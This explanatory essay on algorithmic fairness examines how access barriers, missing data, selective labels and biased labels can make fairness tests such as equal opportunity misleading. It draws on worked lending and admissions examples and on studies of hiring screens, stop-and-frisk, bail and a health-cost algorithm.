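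It's unclear why nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data. Galdón-Clavell suggests that they may not have registered, that staff searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or that an age limit or data-cleaning rule may have removed them. The last explanation is hard to dismiss, because access barriers usually reduce a group's numbers without eliminating it, and it would be strange for a public agency to register no one that age in five years. If a limit or cleaning rule did remove them, we can learn little from the audit about older people's access to the agency, although it still shows that a test of selection rates would not detect their absence.

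Even if the data are complete, 15.6 percent is only a rough benchmark. The labour force includes people who have jobs and aren't looking for new ones, and the agency's target population may contain a smaller share of older people. The dataset also has no information on qualifications or experience, so nobody can use it to calculate true positive rates or service rates. The hiring figures may also be unreliable, because the agency doesn't systematically collect outcomes after sending employers a shortlist.

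Galdón-Clavell has a commercial interest in the subject. Her firm, Eticas, sells audits, and her paper recommends that organizations continuously monitor their systems with help from outside evaluators. The EU's Horizon Europe research programme funded the project.

The audit also found disparities among the candidates who were in the data. In jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.4 percent of women reached the shortlist, compared with 9.5 percent of men, a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for full-time jobs was 0.76. The overall hiring figures did not show these differences, but an auditor could find them by dividing the same records into smaller categories.

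Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when they tested each position separately, about 11 percent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

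Tests of smaller categories can miss adverse impact when few people apply. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions for which fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they expect this led them to undercount the positions with adverse impact. If a barrier keeps most of a group from applying for a job, there may be too few applicants from that group to test whether the employer treats them fairly.

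### When people can apply to several lenders

People who need a loan can often apply to more than one bank, so their chance of getting a loan depends on whether they apply and how many banks they approach. In such a market, a group's service rate is the share of its qualified people who receive at least one offer.

Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023), in *Systemic Fairness*, simulated a market with 20 lenders and 100,000 people, some of whom belonged to a protected group. When everyone applied to all 20 lenders, most people got a loan, and the gap in true positive rates between the groups was small. They then had members of the protected group apply to only three lenders, chosen at random, while everyone else still applied to all 20. The protected group's true positive rate fell and the gap widened.

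The gap also narrowed when the protected group's three lenders came from the more lenient half of the market, though some of this improvement disappeared if lenient lenders charged more and so caused more defaults. Ray and colleagues conclude that policymakers could improve fairness by removing the drawbacks of applying. In the United States, for example, each loan application can slightly lower a person's credit score.

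The simulation is a useful illustration, but it doesn't show that every lender could pass a fairness test while the gap widened. In its basic setup, members of the protected group start out less likely to repay, so a lender that uses the same threshold for everyone may already approve a smaller share of the group's good borrowers. The size of the effect also depends heavily on how strict the lenders are. If each lender independently approves 20 percent of good borrowers from either group, a good borrower who applies to three lenders has a 49 percent chance of at least one offer, and one who applies to 20 has a 99 percent chance. If each lender approves 75 percent, the difference nearly vanishes, because the chances are 98 percent and almost 100 percent.

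Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, prove that a gap can arise even when every lender satisfies equal opportunity. In the simplest version, there are two lenders, and everyone can apply to at least one of them. Each lender wrongly refuses the same share m of good borrowers in both groups, and the two lenders' mistakes are independent. A good borrower who can reach only one lender goes without a loan with probability m. Someone who can reach both goes without only if both make a mistake, which has probability m². If the shares of each group that can reach both lenders are r₁ and r₂, the gap between the groups is

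m × (1 − m) × |r₁ − r₂|

Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 25 percent of good borrowers. If everyone in group 1 can reach both lenders and everyone in group 2 can reach only one, about 94 percent of good borrowers in group 1 get an offer, compared with 75 percent in group 2. Both lenders pass their own tests, and nobody has stayed out of the market completely, but the groups still differ by almost 19 percentage points.

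Correcting a single lender can even create a gap in access between groups. Gradwohl and colleagues describe a market in which one lender serves both groups and a second serves only group 1. The first lender approves all the good borrowers in group 2 but misses some in group 1, so it violates equal opportunity. This does no harm, because the second lender approves the good borrowers in group 1 whom the first one missed. The first lender then adjusts its model to satisfy equal opportunity by refusing good borrowers in group 2 at the same rate, and those borrowers have no other lender.

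To see how often this might happen, Gradwohl and colleagues ran simulations on about 890,000 loans from the online platform Lending Club. The public data contained no demographic information, so they compared people with and without mortgages. When they trained the models on only 300 loans, the adjustment made the market less fair in more than half of the runs, but with 100,000 loans it never did. In this kind of market, the danger seems to come mainly from inaccurate models.

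Real decision makers may not act independently, especially if they buy their models from the same company. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 4 percent for all ten, more than expected by chance. In their simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

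Applying widely would still have helped. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of them. But most people in the data had applied only once, and even a recommendation only gives someone a good chance that a human recruiter will look at their application.

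## When applicants differ from those who stay away

In the bank example, the people who applied were just like the people who stayed away. With real barriers, applicants usually differ from those who stay away. If the difference is larger in one group than in the other, a fairness test can identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. A bank that adjusts its model to pass the test can then widen the gap between the groups.

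### Strong files and modest files

Suppose two groups each contain 500 people who would repay a small loan. In each group, 250 have strong files, with a long credit history and a documented income. The other 250 have modest files, with a shorter history and less paperwork. In group 1, 80 percent of people with each kind of file apply. In group 2, 60 percent of those with strong files apply but only 20 percent of those with modest files, perhaps because people with little paperwork expect a refusal.

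The bank approves every applicant with a strong file and half of those with modest files, regardless of group. It refuses the other half because it can't tell them from applicants who would default.

| Qualified people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply with a strong file | 200 | 150 |
| Apply with a modest file | 200 | 50 |
| Approved with a strong file | 200 | 150 |
| Approved with a modest file | 100 | 25 |
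| True positive rate among applicants | 75% | 87.5% |
| Service rate | 60% | 35% |

The model treats identical files identically, and if everyone applied, it would approve 375 of the 500 qualified people in each group. The bank still violates equal opportunity, because group 2 has a higher true positive rate among applicants. That rate is higher only because most people in group 2 with modest files never applied. An auditor who looked only at applicants would wrongly conclude that the model is too hard on group 1.

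To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank could lower group 2's rate to 75 percent by refusing all of that group's modest files, which would leave 150 of its 200 qualified applicants approved. Or it could raise group 1's rate to 87.5 percent by approving 150 of group 1's 200 modest files instead of 100.

| | Service rate, group 1 | Service rate, group 2 | Exclusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
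| Both rates at 75% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Both rates at 87.5% | 70% | 35% | 35 points |

The gap grows either way. Raising group 1's rate at least harms nobody in group 2, yet it produces the larger gap.

The reason is that group 2's high true positive rate was making up for part of its low participation, and equalizing the rates removes that compensation. As before, p₁ and p₂ are the participation rates of qualified people, here 80 and 40 percent. Let t₁ and t₂ be the true positive rates before the adjustment. If the bank sets both rates to t, the exclusion gap changes by

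p₁ × (t − t₁) + p₂ × (t₂ − t)

When t₂ is higher than t₁ and the bank picks a level between them, neither term is negative and at least one is positive, so the gap grows. If the worse-served group has the lower true positive rate instead, the formula gives a negative number, so the adjustment narrows the gap.

The bank could also shrink the gap in percentage points by lowering both true positive rates below 62.5 percent, but it would then serve less than half of group 1 and less than a quarter of group 2, a smaller share of each group than at the start. Whatever level the bank chooses for both rates, group 2's service rate falls from 58 percent of group 1's to 50 percent, so the gap widens as a ratio.

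### Residual unfairness

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) worked out when a model adjusted to be fair on incomplete data will still be unfair to the people it is used on. They call this "residual unfairness."

Their setup adds two yes-or-no variables. The inclusion variable Z is 1 if a person's record is in the data the developer uses, and T is 1 if the person belongs to the population the model will be used on. In their loan example, Z is 1 for applicants the bank approved in the past, since only they have a repayment record, and T is 1 for every applicant. The developer can calculate true positive rates only for people with Z = 1, but the model will be used on everyone with T = 1.

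The developer enforces equal opportunity by choosing a score threshold for each group, so that the same share of qualified people in the data pass. For each group, let Δ be the true positive rate in the population minus the true positive rate in the data, both calculated at that group's threshold. Kallus and Zhou's Proposition 1 gives the difference between the groups' true positive rates in the population as

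Δ₁ − Δ₂

The proof is short. Each group's rate in the population is its rate in the data plus its Δ. The adjustment makes the rates in the data equal, so they cancel when we subtract one group's population rate from the other's.

In the example of strong and modest files, the applicants are the data and all qualified people are the population. After the bank equalizes at 75 percent, Δ₁ is zero because group 1's applicants have the same mix of files as the whole group. In group 2 the bank now approves only strong files, which make up 75 percent of the group's qualified applicants but 50 percent of its qualified people, so Δ₂ is −25 points. The original model treated the groups alike, but the adjusted one has a residual unfairness of 25 points against group 2, or 12.5 points if the bank equalizes at 87.5 percent.

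Kallus and Zhou then ask which group will lose, and their answer depends on what they call "disparate benefit of the doubt". Suppose a lender has given group 1 the benefit of the doubt by approving many of its creditworthy applicants with mediocre scores, but has approved only the highest-scoring creditworthy applicants from group 2. The creditworthy people from group 2 who appear in the data then have unusually high scores, so the developer can set a high threshold for group 2 and still see most of them pass. When the lender applies the model to the rest of group 2, many more creditworthy people fall below that threshold.

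The strong version of the condition holds when qualified people in the data have scores at or below those of the whole group in group 1, at or above those of the whole group in group 2, and different from those of the whole group in at least one of the two. ("At or below" means that, at every threshold, the share who would pass is no larger in the data than in the whole group.) Kallus and Zhou prove that, under this condition, no threshold-adjusted model can leave group 2 better off than group 1, and at least one leaves group 2 strictly worse off. The strong and modest files meet this condition.

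The strong version often won't hold in practice, because a sensible lender picks the better risks from both groups, which makes both Δs negative. For this case Kallus and Zhou prove a weaker result, that group 2 still loses if its Δ is lower than group 1's throughout the range that contains both thresholds. They also simulated 100,000 loan applicants, whom the lender had screened on their number of bank accounts and missed payments. Any model adjusted to a true positive rate between 58 and 95 percent in the data disadvantaged the group that was already worse off.

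### Stop-and-frisk

Kallus and Zhou tested their argument on New York City's stop-and-frisk program, under which police could stop, question and search people on the street. Police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in around 90 percent of the stops. Kallus and Zhou imagined that the city used the stop records to train a model that chooses whom to search for weapons. The favourable decision is not to search someone, and people without a weapon qualify for it.

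They adjusted the model to satisfy equal opportunity in the records, so that it targeted 11 percent of innocent people in each racial group. Then they estimated what the same model would do in the city's population.

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, stop records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, city population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
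| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A second model, adjusted for equalized odds, wrongly targeted 14 percent of innocent people in every group in the records. In the population, the estimated share ranged from 15 percent for white people to 22 percent for white Hispanic people.

These population figures depend on a doubtful assumption. There are no records of people whom the police never stopped, so Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match census figures for race and police precinct. This assumes that stopped and unstopped people of the same race and precinct are alike. But the model's inputs include the officers' reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement", which should be much more common among people who were stopped. The study shows that a model can pass a fairness test on the recorded stops and fail it in the population, but the exact percentages are less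 reliable.

### From past decisions to barriers on applying

In these examples, the data had been filtered by past decisions about whom police stopped and whom lenders approved. An access barrier acts earlier, by affecting who asks for a decision. Proposition 1 still applies, because its proof does not depend on why someone is missing from the data.

Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) state in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* that a group's true positive rate in the data is correct only if, among its qualified members, the model's prediction is unrelated to whether a person is in the data. Group 2 doesn't meet this condition, because people with strong files are more likely both to apply and to be approved. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Goel and colleagues also trained several fairness methods on data with missing records, and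 on the COMPAS data one method reduced the gap in false positive rates to 0.2 percentage points in training, but the gap was 6.1 points in the test. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) finds that even a model that makes the best possible predictions from its inputs will generally perform differently on each group in a selected population than in the full one.

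Kallus and Zhou assume that the model will eventually decide on everyone in the population, including the kinds of people missing from the data, but people who face an access barrier may never get a decision. Residual unfairness therefore measures how the model would treat the groups if everyone applied, whereas the exclusion gap measures who is served. The bank's original rule had no residual unfairness but still had an exclusion gap of 25 points, so removing all the residual unfairness would not close that gap.

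The two problems interact when a barrier to applying is removed. Suppose the bank has equalized its true positive rates at 75 percent by refusing every modest file from group 2. It then simplifies its form, and the share of group 2's qualified people with modest files who apply rises from 20 to 80 percent. The bank receives 150 more applications from people who would repay and refuses them all. Group 2's service rate stays at 30 percent, and the bank might conclude that the new applicants were all unlikely to repay. A new fairness test would reveal the mistake, because group 2's true positive rate would have dropped to 43 percent.

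People may also stay away because of the model. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) studies candidates who apply only if the expected benefit of passing a screen outweighs the cost of applying. Any change to the screen then changes the pool of people on whom an auditor tests it. If the bank refuses all modest files from group 2, the 50 qualified people who used to submit them have no reason to apply again. The next test includes only strong applicants from group 2. The bank approves them all, so the group's true positive rate is 100 percent against group 1's 75 percent, and the bank appears to favour group 2 more than ever. If it equalizes the rates again by refusing a quarter of group 2's strong files, the group's service rate drops to 22.5 percent. If it instead approves every qualified applicant from group 1, the gap in service rates reaches 50 points.

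### Selective labels

A real bank's labels are selective because it learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, though the example so far has assumed it knows this for all applicants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court sees whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for testing a new system come from the same decision process that the system is meant to improve.

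Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove for three fairness criteria, including equal opportunity, that parity among the people a decision maker accepts does not imply parity in the whole population. If a bank tests for equal opportunity among its borrowers because it knows their outcomes, it always passes. It accepted everyone in this sample, so the true positive rate is 100 percent in both groups. The bank would pass even if it had refused nearly every qualified applicant from group 2.

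This applies when a bank tests the same rule that chose its borrowers. If it tests a new model on old borrowers, the rates can fall below 100 percent and the test can fail. But the old rule approved all of those borrowers, which brings back the residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou describe.

Another criterion, qualification parity, requires that the same share of each group be able to repay. A lender can make this appear true by choosing borrowers who repay at the same rate in each group, even if the groups as a whole differ widely in their ability to repay.

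Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender whose customers have credit scores from 1 to 10. A customer's score rises by one point after repaying a loan and falls by one after defaulting. Because this was a simulation, the researchers knew which refused applicants would have repaid. Three methods with fairness constraints, which measured fairness only among accepted applicants, had true gaps of 30, 37 and 41 percentage points in equal opportunity. A method that ignored fairness had a gap of 38 points, so the constraints achieved very little.

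The researchers' own method predicts the missing outcomes and approves some uncertain applicants to find out whether they repay. It kept the gap to about 3 points, but the lender's total reward was almost a quarter lower than under the method that ignored fairness. The method's guarantee requires that everyone who might be refused also had some chance of approval in the past. A bank can meet this condition for its applicants by occasionally approving people it would otherwise refuse, but it can't do so for people who never apply, so the method addresses selective labels but not access barriers.

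Without such experiments, selective labels can leave a group's true positive rate very uncertain. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from a group, and 54 of them repay. Of the 40 it refused, anywhere from none to all might have repaid. The group's true positive rate could therefore be as high as 100 percent or as low as 57 percent (54 out of 94). Two groups with these same figures could have true positive rates more than 40 points apart.

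Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what an auditor can conclude when some outcomes are missing. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates between two groups. In some cases, they can construct a replacement model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This matters in US employment law, where a practice with a disparate impact can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less of that impact. Liu and colleagues warn that judgments about whether such an alternative exists may be wrong if they rest only on known outcomes.

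### When a barrier keeps the strongest away

The direction of the bias depends on which qualified people are missing. The case of the strong and modest files resembles the closure of US Social Security offices, when claimants with moderate conditions gave up far more often than those with the most severe ones. Other barriers may mostly deter strong candidates. For example, someone with an excellent credit record can borrow elsewhere and might not tolerate a slow, intrusive application.

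Suppose that in group 2, 20 percent of qualified people with strong files apply, as do 60 percent of those with modest files. Everything else is as before, including the bank's original rule. The bank now receives 50 strong and 150 modest files from qualified people in group 2 and approves 125 of the 200. Group 2's service rate is 25 percent, and its true positive rate is 62.5 percent, compared with 75 percent for group 1.

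This time the test correctly identifies the worse-served group, and equalizing the true positive rates narrows the exclusion gap. If the bank raises group 2's true positive rate to 75 percent, that group's service rate rises to 30 percent and the gap falls from 35 points to 30. If the bank instead lowers group 1's true positive rate to 62.5 percent, the gap falls to 25 points, but only because the bank serves fewer people in group 1.

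The residual unfairness has also changed direction. To bring group 2's rate up to 75 percent, the bank approves two thirds of group 2's modest files but still only half of group 1's. A borrower from group 1 could reasonably object that the same file would have had a better chance in the other group. Someone who cares mainly about who is served might accept this difference to offset the barrier, but someone who thinks identical files deserve identical treatment would not.

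Kallus and Zhou use credit card data to show that the group a model disadvantages can depend on how people were excluded from the data. They treated all accepted applicants as the population and compared cardholders below the median age, which was about 32, with older ones. When they removed the tenth with the lowest incomes, models adjusted on the remaining data disadvantaged younger people over a wide range of thresholds. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the adjusted models disadvantaged older people. Younger people in the data tended to earn less but had smaller households, so their income per dependent was about the same as older people's. An auditor who knew only that the data left out "poorer" people could not have predicted which age group would be disadvantaged.

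Kallus and Zhou also prove that there is no residual unfairness if absence depends only on group membership. The earlier bank example was such a case, but they consider these cases rare, since whatever keeps a group away usually affects some of its members more than others.

Enforcing equal opportunity on incomplete data can even repair a model. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider a disadvantaged group whose qualified members go missing from the data at random, regardless of how strong their files are. Suppose an ideal model would accept 300 people from the group, of whom 200 would repay. If two thirds of those 200 are missing, about 67 good borrowers remain alongside 100 who default. A model trained only for accuracy would refuse everyone like them, because most of those left in the data default.

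Equal opportunity prevents this, because the model can't refuse every good borrower in one group while accepting most of them in the other. Blum and Stangl prove that the constrained model is the same one that complete data would have produced. Their proof assumes that both groups are equally qualified and equally predictable, that outcomes are not too noisy, and that the advantaged group is large enough. It also assumes that a qualified person's chance of being missing from the data doesn't depend on what is in their file, which was not true of the bank's group 2.

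### Traits that no file records

In all these examples, people with the same file are equally likely to repay, whether or not they appear in the data. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", even though the absences can be very uneven. The model's estimate of repayment for a given file is then correct for absent people as well. The data misrepresent how common each kind of file is, but a developer who knows the mix of files in the whole population can correct this by reweighting.

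The problem is harder if absence depends on something that isn't in the file. Goel and colleagues give the example of a judge who notices that a defendant's family has come to court. The family's presence may affect the judge's decision and may predict whether the defendant will reoffend, but it isn't in the data. Goel and colleagues prove that when such a trait directly influences both the decision and the outcome, no amount of data on released defendants will reveal the true risk for a given file.

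People deciding whether to apply for a loan are likely to use this kind of information. They know whether their job is secure and whether a relative would help with a missed payment. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that their assumption that data are missing at random may fail when borrowers have other options, because better borrowers may have better options.

Suppose half of the people with modest files have a steady informal income that the form doesn't ask about. Of these, 90 percent would repay, compared with 50 percent of the others, so the average for modest files is 70 percent. In group 1, everyone with a modest file applies, and the bank observes a repayment rate of 70 percent. In group 2, the form is so burdensome that only people with a steady informal income apply, and the bank observes 90 percent. A model trained on these data will rate group 2's modest files above group 1's, although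 the two groups are identical.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, describe how a biased decision maker can cause this effect. A hiring manager who is prejudiced against Black applicants demands more from them, including on unrecorded qualities. The few whom the manager hires tend to be very good. A model trained on the performance of past hires therefore predicts higher productivity for Black applicants, and the more prejudiced the manager was, the more Black applicants the model selects. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal", and they found the same effect in simulations with the New York stop-and-frisk records.

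The reversal depends on what the model predicts. If a developer trains it to imitate the manager's decisions, or labels every rejected applicant a poor performer, the model reproduces the manager's prejudice instead. A bank would make the same mistake if it coded refused applicants as defaulters.

Rambachan and Roth study a different model from Kallus and Zhou, which explains why their results may appear to conflict. In both models, the people who got past a harsh screen look unusually good. A lender that uses one threshold for everyone will then approve more people from their group, whereas a lender that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalize true positive rates will raise the threshold for that group.

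As long as the access barrier remains, the model is right about the informal earners in group 2 who apply, because they do repay 90 percent of the time. It becomes wrong once the barrier comes down and people without a steady income apply too. Their defaults could lead the bank to tighten its rules for group 2. If the barrier had instead kept away the people with a steady income, the bank would have observed a repayment rate of 50 percent and underestimated group 2 from the start.

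Missing data do more damage in some cases than in others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied bail decisions in New York City. A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct. Courts assigned judges to cases almost at random, and some judges released more than 85 percent of defendants, which let the researchers estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone. Correcting for the missing outcomes made the model more accurate but hardly changed the racial difference. They also adjusted the model for fairness using only released defendants, as a developer without their data would have to, and found that the remaining discrimination was small and not statistically significant.

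That result is reassuring about selective labels in this court system. But the judges released 76 percent of white defendants and 69 percent of Black defendants, so most people in both groups were in the data, and in similar proportions. In the bank example, 80 percent of qualified people in group 1 apply to the bank, but only 40 percent in group 2 do. A bank also has no equivalent of a lenient judge to show it what the people who never applied would have done.

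## When poor access weakens a person's record

Many people do apply, but an access barrier has weakened their record. A student who works nights to pay her rent has less time to study, so she gets a lower test score than she otherwise would.

The barrier may have distorted the features (the facts the model uses to make its prediction, such as a test score or a credit history), the label the model learns to predict, or both. If only the features are wrong, a fairness test can find the qualified people the model refused. If the label is wrong too, the test counts those people as unqualified, so refusing them looks correct.

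### The Equity Framework

Naggita and Aguma, who want decision makers to check access before outcomes, give each person two lists of features. The list z is what she would show without obstacles, and x is what she actually shows. They assume that removing obstacles never lowers a feature and raises at least one. The size of a person's obstacles is

O(x, z) = α₁(z₁ − x₁) + α₂(z₂ − x₂) + …

where each α is a weight for how much barriers constrain her on that feature. Suppose night work lowers the student's test score from 80 to 70 and her attendance from 95 percent to 75 percent. With weights of 1 and 0.5, her obstacles come to 10 + 10 = 20. Support worth 20 or more, perhaps a scholarship, gives her full access. In this model, support worth 15 doesn't change her record at all, which is hard to believe of a real student.

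Two of the framework's three conditions are equal access and equal outcomes. Equal access requires that nobody has any obstacles left after receiving support, so two groups with the same small obstacle would both fail. Equal outcomes means equalized odds. Naggita and Aguma measure violations by adding the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, so two gaps in opposite directions could cancel out and hide a violation.

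Equal utilization requires that everyone the model selects later succeeds. For a bank, utilization is the share of approved borrowers who repay. Naggita and Aguma include this condition because obstacles often return after the decision. For example, a court may release a defendant who then misses his hearing because his employer won't give him time off. Naggita and Aguma argue that changing a model to accept people who face obstacles helps only briefly if the obstacles remain.

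They also describe a loop in which retraining can repeat the error. A decision maker often builds the next training set by combining the features people showed when they applied with their later outcomes. The student's low score is paired with the poor grades she gets while still working nights, so the next model learns that students with her score do badly. Naggita and Aguma illustrate the loop with examples but don't measure it. They also assume that obstacles affect only the values of people's features, so the framework doesn't represent people who never apply.

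### From two people to two hundred

Naggita and Aguma use a hypothetical example to show that equal outcomes can hide unequal access. One model selects anyone with a score of at least 6. Person b faces no obstacles and scores 6. Person a would also score 6, but obstacles reduce the score to 5, so the model selects only b. A second model has a threshold of 5.5 and comes with support that removes a's obstacles, so it selects both. Naggita and Aguma conclude that the two models achieve equal outcomes, although only the second provides equal access.

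The example doesn't establish this. Suppose a and b belong to different groups, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. If a's label is "unqualified", a's group has no qualified members, so its true positive rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). The false positive rate of b's group is also undefined. If a's label is "qualified", the true positive rates are 0 and 100 percent, and the first model violates equalized odds. A demographic parity test would detect the difference in either case, because the model selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

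*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) cites Naggita and Aguma as showing that a system can satisfy equalized odds and still promote inequity. That conclusion is correct but needs a larger example.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply to a university, and 60 in each group would qualify if they had full access. Nobody in group 1 faces obstacles, but obstacles in group 2 leave only 30 people with qualifying features and labels. The university's model predicts the recorded labels perfectly.

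| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would qualify with full access | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded as qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Selected | 60 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate, recorded labels | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, recorded labels | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, full-access labels | 100% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels while selecting half as many people from group 2 as from group 1. It also satisfies predictive parity, because everyone it selects is qualified according to the records. Everyone applied, so the service rate equals the true positive rate. The exclusion gap is therefore zero on the recorded labels and 50 percentage points on the full-access labels. Counting the whole target population reveals people who didn't apply, but it doesn't correct wrong labels.

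*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that neither equalized odds nor calibration (the version of predictive parity for graded scores) prevents a model from preserving a bias already in the labels. Its example is a police force that is more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have broken parole.

People may disagree about whether the other 30 members of group 2 are qualified. If an exam system lost their papers, they have the ability and the label is false. If they worked nights and learned less, the label may correctly predict that they would struggle on the course. The university would then need to offer support as well as places. Someone who thinks fairness depends only on present ability would say the model treats these students fairly, even if society has not.

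The result is different if the labels are correct and only the features are distorted. Suppose the 30 students have the same weak files as the 40 unqualified people in their group, and the model refuses all 70. The true positive rates are now 100 percent and 50 percent, so the model violates equal opportunity, and an auditor can detect the violation. Fixing it is harder, because the university can't admit all 30 without also admitting the other 40 unless it collects better information.

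### Health costs as a measure of need

The best-known example of a distorted label comes from American health care. Many hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

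The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45 percent.

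The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

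The reason was that the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, child care and a lack of information can keep even insured patients from getting care. They also point to discrimination and distrust of doctors. The study doesn't separate these causes, so the $1,801 difference doesn't measure access barriers alone.

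To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients near the threshold were equally ill. This simulated change raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Black patients were considerably sicker on average than White patients and needed a larger share of the places than they received. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those automatically identified, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for White patients. An auditor who checked only demographic parity, which compares selection rates, might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

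The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

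Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen the patients predicted to be sickest within each score band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

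Later work supports the diagnosis. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a measure of how differently a model learns from each group's data. Black and White patients differed significantly on this measure among those with high predicted costs, but not among those with many predicted chronic conditions.

Removing some predictors can also help, even if the label stays the same. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data and kept future costs as the label. They trained one model on everything available and another on current health alone, without demographics or past costs. However many places the program had, the simpler model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Past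 costs help to predict future costs, but they also reflect who has had good access to care.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out a feature can help when, among otherwise similar people, the feature's correlation with the label has the opposite sign from its correlation with the outcome of interest. Their example is the use of arrests to predict crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again. But that person may have committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer crimes there to be arrested the same number of times.

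Even a good measure of illness may not show who would benefit most from extra care. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* compares choosing Medicaid patients by risk with choosing them by expected benefit. Choosing by benefit was associated with fewer emergency visits and hospital stays among Black, Hispanic and White patients, and the size of the effect did not clearly differ between the groups.

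### Illnesses that nobody tested for

Measuring illness directly still leaves out people who haven't been diagnosed. Many medical datasets record a patient as healthy if nobody tested them. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 90 of them in group 1 but only 60 in group 2. A model that predicted the dataset's labels perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, but it would miss 10 infections in group 1 and 40 in group 2.

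*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) distinguishes undertesting from a difference in testing rates. Undertesting means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. A younger group may need fewer tests, so a lower rate doesn't prove undertesting.

They also show that undertesting doesn't always make a model less accurate for one group than for the other. If the two groups have the same mix of features, and the same features imply the same risk, the model can't tell the groups apart, so it may underestimate risk, but equally for both. In simulations where one group had a higher risk, the model's accuracy gap grew as doctors tested that group less. When they instead undertested the lower-risk group, the gap in how well the model ranked patients within each group stayed very small, because that group had fewer sick people to miss.

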